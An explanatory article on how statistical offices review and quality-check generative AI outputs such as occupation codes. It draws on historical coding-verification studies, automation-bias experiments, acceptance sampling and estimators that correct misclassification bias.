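# Human review and quality assurance of generative AI outputs in official statistics

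## How official statistics are made and where generative AI enters

Official statistics are figures on a country's population, economy and society, such as the unemployment rate, inflation and the census count, produced by a public body called a statistical office. Governments use them to set policy, and central banks and businesses use them to plan. In recent years, statistical offices have begun to try generative artificial intelligence (AI) in nearly every part of this work. Generative AI is software that produces new text, code or data on request. Most of the tools are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text.

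In human review, a person examines a generative model's output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Quality assurance is broader and includes the tests, samples and rules a statistical office uses to check that a whole process works. How well either can detect errors depends on where the output falls in the production process and how many similar outputs there are.

### From questionnaire to published rate

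Statistical offices share a common description of their work, the *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (GSBPM), published in 2025 by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It divides the production of a statistic into eight phases: specify needs, design, build, collect, process, analyse, disseminate and evaluate. Offices may return to earlier phases, run several at once or skip some. Once a survey is running, they usually don't repeat the first three, so a flaw in a questionnaire recurs in every round until someone revises the design. The model also allows for a formal sign-off between phases, in which someone certifies that one phase's output is fit for use in the next, but each office decides how explicit to make it.

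Sweden's unemployment rate, for example, was 8.8 percent in 2025. Statistics Sweden's *Unemployment remained at an elevated level in 2025* (2026) reports 510,000 unemployed people aged 15 to 74 in a labour force (the employed and the unemployed together) of 5,773,000. These figures are estimates from a survey. According to the survey's quality declaration, *Labour Force Surveys (LFS)* (2026), Statistics Sweden draws a monthly sample of 17,000 people from the population register and interviews most of them once a quarter over two years. People count as unemployed if they had no work in a given week, had looked for work in the last four weeks and could start within a fortnight. People due to start a job within three months also count if they could have started sooner.

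In the design and build phases, statisticians turn that definition into questions, often several for one variable to reduce misunderstandings. An LLM can draft or translate the questions, or generate simulated answers for a first test. In 2026 this was still largely research. A poster list from the US National Academies includes Census Bureau work on LLMs as expert reviewers of survey translations and on people and AI developing surveys together. *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (Gerard, 2026) reports a talk by the computer scientist Kristina Gligorić, who suggested that agencies might pretest questions on simulated respondents. She then asked how an agency would know whether the answers are informative or only add noise.

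Statistical offices can use generative AI in interviews during data collection. For example, the UK Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* uses an LLM to ask additional questions about people's jobs in a national labour force survey. The types of use listed in UNECE's online repository also include chatbots for respondents and interviewers.

More people handle individual records in the process phase than in any other. Respondents describe their work in their own words, and a clerk or a program must turn "chef in the armed forces" into industry and occupation codes. These codes determine every table of employment by industry, but they don't affect the unemployment rate, which depends only on who has work and who is looking for it. At the US Census Bureau, LLM coding has gone beyond a trial. Lynda Laughlin, who heads the bureau's industry and occupation statistics branch, described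 a move from older automatic coding software to LLM-based systems, and Gerard reports that about 500,000 fewer cases a year now go to clerks. In 2012, the older software coded about 30 percent of cases and clerks coded the rest.

After coding, staff edit the data by correcting faulty values and filling in missing ones. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports that some offices were using or exploring generative AI for editing, and that several were working on synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble real ones. Synthetic data was still a subject of research posters two years later, according to NISS's *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

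The last step of the phase is estimation, in which a program weights the sample to represent the whole population and adds up the results. Statisticians increasingly use an LLM to write or translate such programs. By 2024, Ireland's Central Statistics Office had a tool in production that translates code from SAS, a commercial statistics package, into the free language R. One mistake in a weighting program can change every figure in the release, so checking program code is very different from checking a single occupation code.

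The analyse and disseminate phases produce text. Choi and colleagues describe a Statistics Canada experiment in which an LLM drafted reports from census data and people reviewed them for accuracy. At a two-day European hackathon in June 2025, staff from several offices built a tool that summarises statistical reports in the local language and in English, and two others that extract figures from PDF files and classify web pages. Engdahl (2026), in *WP12 LLM prototype A*, describes none of the three as ready for production, and the teams had no time for a formal evaluation. There are few published examples for the evaluate phase, though Statistics Netherlands has experimented with sorting respondents' comments on questionnaires into categories.

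### How far offices have gone

The broadest count comes from a UNECE project on generative AI, run under a group of chief statisticians, which surveyed 37 national and four international organisations in 2024. Choi and colleagues report that 71 percent were using or experimenting with AI for program code, 46 percent for data processing, 46 percent for texts such as press releases and 39 percent for analysis. Only two organisations, or 5 percent, were neither using nor experimenting with AI. These shares combine daily use with brief trials, so they are a better measure of interest in AI than of dependence on it.

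Choi and colleagues give no figure for how often offices name human review as a safeguard. The measures they list against risk are internal policies, staff training and models that an office runs on its own machines, and most of the organisations had no policy yet. AIML4OS's *WP4 Survey 1 Results*, which covers 29 European institutions, leaves a similar gap, though it asked about machine learning in general. Of the 29 institutions, 26 use machine learning, and ten of those have rules specific to it. Asked what the rules cover, the ten mostly described data protection and quality frameworks; one has a working group that reviews planned uses. The results don't mention any institution naming human review of individual outputs. This is weak evidence about practice, since an office may check its outputs without having a written rule about it. *State of the Statistical System 2026*, from the UK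 regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), says there is no single overall view of how much AI the country's statistical system uses.

Statistics Netherlands began investigating generative AI in September 2023. It used only open-source models on its own hardware, because the Dutch government had in principle barred national bodies from using public services such as ChatGPT without a contract. *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change* (Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel, 2025) describes a trial of a chat assistant with 50 staff and a code assistant with 20 developers, after which the project recommended going ahead with both. Classifying free text, which would feed directly into statistics, was kept to a small group of experienced data scientists, and nothing had reached production.

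The office first tried to write separate rules for each type of use, but there was always some nuance that did not fit. It settled for general guidelines, which Ponsen and colleagues themselves call abstract. They also argue that with the chat assistant "human oversight is guaranteed", since the tool cannot run unless a person types a request. But that person's presence does not guarantee that they read the answer critically.

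Statistics Sweden's *AI policy* (2025), in force since January 2026, distinguishes between AI in statistical production, generative AI that supports programming and documentation close to production, AI for administrative work, and systems that communicate with the public. Steering groups decide on any AI before it enters production, and the office accepts responsibility for everything it publishes. In a May 2026 report to the government, Statistics Sweden (SCB, 2026) listed five main AI systems in production. They code occupations, fill in missing occupations, code foreign education, set the order of telephone interviews and move businesses to a new industry classification.

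The report describes all five as machine learning and none as generative, but the distinction is not clear-cut. *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025), an abstract on the industry work, has "llm" among its keywords and describes combining model and manual coding.

This fits an estimate by Jakob Engdahl of Statistics Sweden, in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Official Statistics*, that 10 to 20 percent of machine-learning and generative models reach robust production.

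### Why a language model's errors are hard to see

An LLM works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Training has set the model's internal numbers so that likely continuations get high probabilities, and further training favours answers that people or automatic tests rate as good. The basic procedure does not look anything up. Developers can attach a search tool or a database, but the model still composes the answer in the same way.

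A wrong answer from generative AI reads as fluently as a right one. Data Foundation's *Setting the Standard* calls the tendency to produce plausible but possibly incorrect information a particular challenge for bodies whose reputation rests on accuracy. A clerk who is unsure of an industry code may leave the field blank or ask a colleague, whereas a model with no instruction to abstain will usually return a real, correctly formatted code for the wrong industry. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones are no easier to spot.

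Models also repeat their mistakes. A model uses the same parameters for every record, so if it files one army chef under restaurants, it will probably do the same with the next hundred. Clerks also share some errors, because they use the same manual or took the same training course, but their personal habits bias their coding in different directions. Many systems choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce two different answers. This randomness adds variation without removing the model's bias.

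The leaning can also change overnight. Engdahl warns that the models on the platform behind the European prototypes are regularly updated or replaced, and advises users to lock the version or adapt their code. But there is also pressure to switch to newer models, because older ones are quickly overtaken. Ponsen and colleagues note that the best open-source model in a December 2023 ranking was seventh overall and had dropped 90 places by June 2024. If the model behind a monthly series changes in April, a test result from March holds only for the old version, and an apparent shift in employment by industry may come from the new one.

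### Random and systematic error

Statistics Sweden divides the uncertainty in its labour force figures into random errors, which make estimates less precise, and systematic errors, which skew them in one direction. If each of *n* records has an independent error that averages zero, the errors partly cancel, and the error in the total grows only with the square root of *n*, while the total itself grows with *n*. If every record is off by the same amount *b*, the total is off by *n* times *b*, and a larger sample does not reduce the error relative to the total.

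A coder with a higher accuracy rate can produce less accurate published totals. Suppose 1,000 people work in industry A and 1,000 in industry B. A coder who confuses the two at random in 5 percent of cases makes about 100 errors, but about 50 people move each way, so the errors mostly cancel and each total is typically off by about ten. Another coder codes everyone in B correctly but always codes the same 50 people in A as B. This coder makes half as many errors, but both totals are off by 50.

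Even random errors cancel out only when similar numbers of people are misclassified in each direction. In the Swedish figures, if a process misclassified 1 percent of the employed and 1 percent of the unemployed, about 52,600 employed people would be counted as unemployed and 5,100 unemployed people as employed. The measured unemployment rate would be 9.7 percent instead of 8.8.

A statistical office can calculate the random uncertainty due to sampling from the sample itself. Measuring systematic error requires special evaluations. Statistics Sweden says these often take a lot of resources, and it does them only occasionally. Its studies indicate that systematic errors have little effect on most of its labour force statistics. Those studies evaluated the survey as the office has run it, so the finding would need to be tested again if an LLM took over one of the steps.

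### Where a person can check

There are four places for a human check, and they differ mainly in how many outputs a person actually sees.

The plausibility check comes at the end and takes the least work. A statistician judges whether totals and trends look credible, without opening individual records. Swedish unemployment rose by 0.4 percentage points in 2025. If a faulty program doubled the unemployment rate, the statistician would notice at once without reading any code. An error of a few tenths of a percentage point, however, could pass for a real change in the labour market. If the same error has been there every month since the model was introduced, the trend stays intact and nobody has a reason to look for it.

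Earlier in the process, software can flag only the records that break a rule or that the model codes with low confidence. Trained staff then check or code these records one by one, which is called clerical review. This focuses their time on the difficult cases if the software flags the right ones, but they never see a record that the model codes wrongly with high confidence. At the 2026 meeting that Gerard reports, Laughlin said that agencies need to know where a model's errors concentrate, how they affect published figures and when human review remains necessary.

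Reviewing a random sample can catch mistakes the model made with high confidence, because records are chosen whether or not they were flagged. An office can use the sample to estimate how often the model errs and in which direction, but reviewers correct only the records in the sample. Random sampling also often misses rare errors. If one record in 500 has a certain error, a sample of 200 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

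Reading every output before use suits work with few outputs where each one matters a great deal, such as a questionnaire, a program or a press release. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used LLMs to help update its occupation classification, with a potential saving of over 1,600 working hours according to Choi and colleagues. People reviewed the results, and the bureau disclosed its use of AI when it released the draft for comment. Reviewing occupation codes for 500,000 records, at one minute each, would take more than 8,000 hours and largely cancel the time saving that led the office to use the model. Even when every output is read, the quality of the check depends on the reviewer's miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that he or she accepts as right.

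## What a person catches when checking a suggested answer

When clerks coded a census by hand, other clerks reviewed the codes, and from the 1960s statisticians in Sweden and the United States measured how many errors the review removed. A clerk who reviews an occupation code from an LLM has a very similar job. She reads what the respondent wrote, sees a code that is probably right, and decides whether to keep it.

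### Dependent and independent verification

In *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, Lyberg (1986) distinguishes two ways to verify a classification code. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the first coder's answer and keeps or changes it. In independent verification, one or more other people code the same record without seeing the first answer, and a rule such as a majority vote decides which code stands. Anyone who reads and corrects a text, a program or a classification code from an LLM is doing dependent verification.

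Three rates determine how much error a dependent check leaves behind. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *o* the overcorrection rate, which is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. Then:

error rate after review = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *o*

The term *e* × *m* covers the errors the reviewer missed, and (1 − *e*) × *o* covers the errors the reviewer added. The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also finds the right answer, which is optimistic for difficult codes.

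A reviewer who misses half of a model's errors (*m* = 0.5) and wrongly changes 1 percent of its correct codes (*o* = 0.01) lowers an error rate (*e*) of 10 percent to 5.9 percent. The same reviewer lowers a 2 percent error rate only to 1.98 percent, and raises a 1 percent error rate to about 1.5 percent. Review reduces error only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, when *e* × (1 − *m*) is larger than (1 − *e*) × *o*. This gets harder as the model improves. An office therefore needs to know both *m* and *o* for its own reviewers, and it can't work out either from the number of corrections they make.

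### Clerks checking clerks

In 1967, Statistics Sweden tested the dependent verification it had used in its 1965 census. It drew a sample of forms that clerks had coded and verified, and three especially skilled coders independently coded them again. A code counted as correct if at least two of them chose it, and an expert decided the cases where all three differed.

Lyberg gives detailed results for one part of the sample. The original coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases when coding each person's relationship to the head of the household, a simple one-digit code, and verification cut these to 9. For industry, which has a three-digit code, verification cut the errors from 80 to 53 in 548 cases. It removed only about a third of the industry errors and left almost one code in ten wrong.

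These are net figures. If the verifiers had corrected 30 industry codes and made three correct ones wrong, the total would also have fallen by 27, so the results do not show how many errors the verifiers missed and how many they introduced. The benchmark was also imperfect, since all three skilled coders agreed on only 86 percent of the industry codes. Lyberg thinks that counting every disagreement with the majority as an error probably makes verification look worse than it was.

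Statistics Sweden often assumed that verifiers leave half of the errors unchanged. Later experiments by Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), reported in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, fit that rule of thumb, with control coders missing at least half of the errors. People who checked a list of housing units did better, but added only 81 percent of the missing units.

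The Swedish check cost more than 20 percent as much as the original coding. Lyberg did not consider the money wasted, because having a check has a good psychological effect on everyone involved. But he argued that the better coders should code and the weaker ones verify, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Suppose one group of coders is wrong in 20 percent of cases and another in 10 percent, and that verifiers from either group catch half of the errors. Then 10 percent of the final codes are wrong if the better group verifies, but only 5 percent if it does the coding. Managers resisted the idea. The same arithmetic is a reason to spend money on a better model before spending it on more reviewers, as long as reviewers do not miss a larger share of errors when errors become rarer.

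The best American evidence comes from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), whose staff coded the medical conditions on almost two million death records a year. Harris's *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* reports that in some studies, dependent verifiers, who see the original code while checking it, accepted as many as 70 percent of the wrong codes, though they almost never changed a right one.

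Verifiers did much better in an experiment that Harris and French (1980) reported in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*. Ten of the unit's best coders checked the codes on 8,973 death certificates, and experts coded the same certificates without seeing anyone else's work. By the experts' codes, the original coders had made 1,180 errors in about 27,600 codes, or 4.27 percent. The verifiers found 811 of these errors and missed 369, or 31 percent. They also marked 357 correct codes, about 1.4 percent, as wrong.

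If the verifiers' codes had replaced the originals, 726 errors (369 + 357) would have remained, or 2.6 percent. Although the verifiers caught more than two-thirds of the errors, the total would have fallen by less than 40 percent. The actual harm was probably smaller, because some certificates allowed more than one acceptable code. Harris and French estimate that about 156 of the verifiers' objections involved such certificates.

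The verifiers raised 1,168 objections, almost exactly the number of actual errors. Using their objections to estimate the original error rate would have given 4.24 percent, which is nearly right only because the false alarms happened to offset the misses. False alarms and misses did not balance in ordinary production. NCHS measured an error rate of 2.5 percent in 1973 using dependent verification, and 3.2 percent in 1974 after it switched to independent verification with virtually the same staff and instructions.

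Harris and French think the verifiers in the experiment did unusually well because they knew that others would analyse their work and because nobody was timing them. In 1973, NCHS had paid cash awards for above-average volume, and a verifier had to retype a record only if she changed something, so agreeing was the quickest way to earn an award. The experiment's conditions would be hard to reproduce in daily work, since offices often choose dependent verification because they are short of time, and checking the verifiers takes more staff.

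### Coding without seeing the first answer

Independent verification removes the influence of the first answer. At NCHS, one coder coded a whole batch of 2,000 to 4,000 death certificates, and two others coded a 10 percent sample of it without seeing the first coder's codes. A computer compared the three sets of codes, and a code counted as correct if two coders agreed on it. If the first coder's error rate was above 5 percent, a fourth coder recoded the whole batch. This is a form of acceptance sampling, in which a batch is accepted or rejected based on a sample.

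In the experiment by Harris and French, all three original coders agreed in about 90 percent of cases, and only two agreed in 9 percent. According to Harris, a unanimous code was right 98.5 percent of the time, but a code chosen by two coders out of three was right slightly less than 80 percent of the time. The majority is wrong when two coders make the same mistake. Lyberg repeats an example from medical coding, in which one instruction says to assign code 111 for a certain diagnosis and a later one says to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. If two coders stop reading before the later instruction, they outvote the coder who follows it, and her correct code is recorded as an error.

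In 1982 NCHS moved to a version in which two people code each sampled record and a third decides only when they disagree, which Harris expected in about 7 percent of cases. Together with smaller samples, this change cut the annual staff time for measuring coding quality by 75 percent. But it misses any error that both coders make. When Harris and French simulated such a system with their data, the measured error rate of the original coders was 3.05 percent instead of 4.27 percent.

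An LLM tends to repeat its mistakes, so a second run of the same model is a poor independent check. Having a clerk and a model code separately is a better check, though a model trained on past clerks' codes may reproduce their coding habits.

The main obstacle to an independent check is that it takes about as long as coding the record from scratch. Statistics Sweden did not use it throughout the 1970 census for that reason. The second answer is not fully reliable either. Lyberg mentions cases in which a coder who was given the same records twice changed more than 10 percent of the codes.

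Independent verification also works only where there is a single right answer. Two statisticians who write a press release from the same table will produce two different texts, and a majority vote can't settle which is correct. Someone has to read the texts, and many of the programs, that a model writes.

### Suggestions labelled as AI

Eckman and Kreuter, who had studied verification with Lyberg, later studied suggestions from AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people from Prolific, an online platform where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, presented as "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written all the suggestions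 themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that LLMs had made in earlier work on the same task.

The experiment varied three conditions, each with two versions, which gave eight groups. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the normal £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10 percent. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and in these everyone saw four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

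People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught about 82 percent of the errors in digits, such as two swapped numerals, and 77 percent of the values taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required knowing the rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, although the rules were on every screen. People also rejected correct answers. In one case, 79 percent of participants rejected a correct suggestion that only someone who knew the two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity could recognize as correct.

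A reviewer can find a swapped digit just by comparing two numbers on the same screen, but has to know the coding rules to spot an industry code that is valid but wrong. The 31 percent figure is therefore more relevant to coding than the 82 percent figure.

The results on required corrections are mixed. In a simple comparison of groups, people who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent (p = 0.028). In the regression, which adjusts for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, they again made fewer corrections and rejected fewer right suggestions, but their accuracy was no different. In the abstract, Beck and colleagues mention only that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.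 The experiment shows that extra work discourages corrections, but not that it made the reviewed data less accurate.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the suggestions are wrong. In the experiment, more than half of the scored suggestions were. If a model is wrong in only 5 percent of cases, discouraging corrections could reduce the number of errors, because reviewers would wrongly change fewer right suggestions, even though more of the model's mistakes would survive. But those mistakes may do more harm to a published total, because they are more likely to be systematic than a reviewer's needless changes. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, in which the errors left after people corrected a machine's labels were more systematic than the errors of people labelling without the machine's suggestions.

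The bonus had no effect on accuracy, and neither did the first three suggestions. Accuracy was more closely related to participants' attitudes to AI. Those who had expressed a favourable view in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so this is a correlation. More than half of the participants had not taken the survey.

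People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones, so an office could not have used a log of reviewing times to find the errors people missed.

The experiment had no group that did the task without suggestions, so it cannot show how much of this was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. Someone who missed a rule error may not have understood the rule, and might have chosen the same wrong figure unaided. The experiment also had no group that saw the same suggestions labelled as a person's work, though the older coding studies suggest that people would have deferred to those as well.

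### Crowdworkers and trained staff

Trained statisticians would presumably catch more of the rule errors than crowdworkers, because they know their own classification rules. Beck and colleagues say that experts may behave differently. It is less clear that training helps people notice a swapped digit on the two-hundredth record of the day. The NCHS verifiers were trained, were among the best coders in the unit and knew that someone would study their work, but still missed 31 percent of the errors.

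Studies disagree about whether experts who work with AI show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people who use AI to analyse data and make decisions. In many of these, the AI made one recommendation and the person accepted or rejected it, much as a clerk does with a suggested code. Even among studies with this design, some found automation bias in domain experts and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the contradictions come from poorly described tasks and too little testing with intended users. We therefore can't assume that a finding of little or no bias among clinicians applies to coders, who see far more cases and spend much less time on each.

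Experts can also benefit from AI without improving on its answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians received an AI's opinion either first or as a second opinion. Clinicians made better diagnoses under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that clinicians with AI did better than the AI alone. To find out whether review is worthwhile, a statistical office has to compare the reviewed codes with the model's unreviewed codes, as well as with the codes clerks produce by themselves.

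A small experiment with planted errors comes closer to measuring what experts catch. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to score teaching videos from 1 to 5. The participants first scored every video alone. Then they saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original, and kept 26 that a viewer could recognise as wrong from the video.

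The teachers could tell planted scores from sound ones, but far from perfectly. In random pairs of one planted and one sound score, their agreement ratings were lower for the planted score 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was even though they had already formed their own opinion of each video and the instructions had warned them that the AI could be wrong. Dong and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that experts use the AI critically. The teachers' own scores also moved closer to the reference scores after they saw the AI's. But the researcher who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments, so part of this improvement may be circular. Judging teaching is also more subjective than coding an occupation.

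### Ways to make review catch more

The most direct remedy is to have people decide before they see the suggestion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. In a coding unit, the clerk would enter a code, and the software would show the model's code only if the two differed. This is close to independent verification and costs almost as much, so an office could probably afford it only for a sample or for the codes that matter most. The result with the teachers also suggests that deciding first does not fully prevent over-reliance.

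Offices can also change how much work a rejection creates for the reviewer. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the suggestions and another should correct those rejected, so that nobody saves work by agreeing. Offices should apply the same principle when they ask for reasons. If a clerk has to write a justification only when she overrules the model, she has an incentive to agree, just as retyping created one at NCHS. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove that incentive, but it would also slow down work on every record.

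*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but that they help when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For an occupation code, that probably means showing the relevant line of the coding manual next to the respondent's own words for the clerk to compare. A fluent paragraph on why the code fits gives the clerk more to read without providing anything to check it against.

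Guidance from the model itself may not help much either. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), one group checked GPT-4's answers with online research, while another also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. People who knew that the system was right most of the time were hard to help.

People are also worse at finding things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, and the miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, *m* rises as *e* falls, so reviewers would miss a larger share of a better model's errors. This is an extrapolation,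 because the students weren't checking suggestions, but errors would also be rare in a whole census coded by a good model.

Adding reviewers does not solve this problem when they decide by majority. If each of three reviewers catches an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is better than one reviewer when *p* is 0.8 (the majority catches 0.90) but worse when *p* is 0.4 (it catches 0.35). In Epping and colleagues' data, the majority of seven students likewise missed more cancerous cells than a single student did when one cell in ten was cancerous. An office could instead send a record to an expert whenever any reviewer objects, which would catch more errors but also send the expert every reviewer's false alarms.

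A more promising approach is to mix in records with known answers. Coding units have long used such gold-standard sets, which Lyberg calls master sets, to train coders and to notice when their work gets worse. If the set includes deliberate errors that look like the other suggestions, an office can directly measure each reviewer's miss rate and overcorrection rate. Statistics Sweden built a master set for its 1970 census but found it most useful for training. Coders worked with it for two weeks before starting on real forms.

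Checking items with known answers can also change how people review. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. People also received feedback on images with known answers, and the share of these showing a cancerous cell was either one in five or one in two. People for whom that share was one in two missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images, and so did people who gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

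Part of this gain came from a greater readiness to answer "cancerous", which evens out misses and false alarms. In a coding unit with a very accurate model, most codes are already right, so the same shift would raise *o* on those codes and could do more harm than good. It therefore makes sense to measure both rates in a small trial of such a mix before using it on a whole census.

The alertness that follows a visible mistake may also be short-lived. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects, which nothing on the screen pointed to. Participants were often very confident after missing one, and learning the outcome did not make them less confident in the next round. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came directly after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These small samples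 suggest that an occasional planted error would not keep reviewers alert for long.

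## Checking samples and correcting the totals

When reviewers check a random sample of an LLM's codes, the office can use the results to decide whether to accept a batch, or to measure the model's errors and subtract them from the total. Either way, the outcome depends on how many errors the reviewers miss.

### The chance that a bad batch passes

In acceptance sampling, people check *n* random records from a batch, and the office accepts the batch if they find no more than *a* errors. If they find more, clerks recode the whole batch. Let *e* again be the share of wrong codes and *m* the reviewers' miss rate. For each record in the sample, the chance that a reviewer finds an error is *q* = *e* × (1 − *m*). The number of errors found then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin:

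chance of passing = sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for *k* = 0, 1, …, *a*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* records out of *n*.

In the early 1980s NCHS moved to a plan for its death records with *n* = 90 and *a* = 7, according to Harris, so a batch passes if reviewers find no more than 7 errors in a sample of 90. If 14 percent of the codes in a batch are wrong, the sample contains 12.6 errors on average. Reviewers who find every error pass the batch 5.3 percent of the time. Reviewers who miss half of the errors find 6.3 on average and pass it 70.6 percent of the time.

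The older NCHS plan allowed 45 errors in 900 codes. The table combines Harris's figures for the two plans with results from the formula.

| True error rate | 90 codes, none missed | 90 codes, half missed | 900 codes, none missed | 900 codes, half missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 97% | over 99% | 94% | over 99% |
| 6% | 83% | 99% | 11% | over 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 92% | under 1% | 54% |
| 14% | 5% | 71% | under 1% | 1% |

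The larger sample distinguishes good batches from bad ones much more reliably, but only if reviewers find the errors. If they miss half of them, a batch with 10 percent errors will appear to have 5 percent, no matter how many codes they check.

NCHS could use the smaller sample because its coders' error rate was only about 3 percent and an occasional bad batch did little harm. But Harris warns that the smaller sample takes longer to reveal a decline in overall coding quality. This is a bigger risk with an LLM, because the same model codes every batch and a bad update affects all of them.

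Reviewers could save time by stopping as soon as the result is clear. In theory, this would have cut one NCHS sample from 500 codes to 61. But errors tend to cluster, so reviewers who work through a batch in order and stop early may miss a cluster near the end. NCHS tested a version that drew each stage of the sample from the whole batch. That version still needed dependent verification to reach a decision efficiently, so NCHS looked for other ways to save.

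Lyberg adds that an office has to know the usual error rate before it can choose a sensible plan. If the rate is above the target, so many batches fail that checking everything may be cheaper.

When clerks coded records, each batch was one person's work, so rejecting a batch kept a weak coder's errors out of the statistics. With an LLM, it makes more sense to group records by the code the model assigned, since a model may code nurses well and army chefs badly. A rejected batch then has to go to people or to a model with different instructions.

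### How coding errors distort a published share

Acceptance sampling counts errors without regard to their direction, but direction determines what happens to a total. Suppose an office uses a model to estimate the share of workers in one industry. Let *p* be the true share, *s* the share of the industry's workers whom the model codes correctly, and *f* the share of all other workers whom it wrongly places in the industry. Then:

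reported share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

With *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.02, a true share of 10 percent is reported as 8.5 + 1.8 = 10.3 percent, which is nearly right. If the true share then falls to 5 percent, the reported share is 4.25 + 1.9 = 6.15 percent, almost a quarter too high.

Statisticians call this misclassification bias. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) shows that, unless the model is perfect, the bias disappears at only one true share. In this notation, that share is *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*), or 11.8 percent in the example. The first figure was nearly right only because the true share, 10 percent, happens to be close to 11.8 percent.

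The model codes 96.7 percent of all workers correctly when the true share is 10 percent and about 97.4 percent when it is 5 percent. If the share fell from 10 to 5 percent, an acceptance sample would therefore show a slight improvement in accuracy even though the bias had grown from 0.3 to 1.15 percentage points.

A plausibility check would probably not catch the problem either. The model multiplies every real change by *s* − *f*, here 0.83, so a fall of 5 points appears as a fall of 4.15. A statistician who knows that the industry is in decline would find that believable. She would be more likely to notice a sudden change in the model. If an update doubled *f* to 4 percent, the reported share would jump from 6.15 to 8.05 percent with no change in the industry. But she could not tell from the jump alone whether the model or the labour market had caused it. To find out, she would need an independent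 source, such as a tax register, or a sample of the records.

The bias is proportionally worst for small categories. If an industry employs 0.5 percent of workers, the same model's codes would put its share at 2.4 percent, nearly five times the true figure. An experienced statistician would notice this by comparing the result with earlier figures coded by people, but a new series that the model has coded from the start has no such figures.

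Totals can also look right when more detailed figures are badly wrong. Lyberg cites a 1965 study of the Swedish labour force survey, which found that only 40 percent of the measured moves between major occupation groups were real and the rest were coding errors. Random errors can cancel out in the number of people in each occupation, but they add up when statisticians count how many people changed occupation. An LLM that gives the same job description the same code every time might produce fewer false moves than clerks do. But if the office changed models between two interviews, many people could appear to change occupation at once.

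### Correcting the total

If people code a random sample of the records correctly, the office can estimate how far the model's total is off:

corrected share = model's share in all records + average of (human code − model code) in the sample

A code counts as 1 if it puts the person in the industry and 0 if it doesn't. In machine learning this method is called prediction-powered inference. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s under the name difference estimator. The bias disappears however bad the model is, because the sample is random. A better model only makes the estimate more precise.

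Suppose the true share is 5 percent and people code 2,000 random records. On average, they find 38 people the model wrongly placed in the industry and 15 it wrongly left out. The average difference is −23 / 2,000, or −1.15 percentage points, which brings the reported 6.15 percent down to 5 percent.

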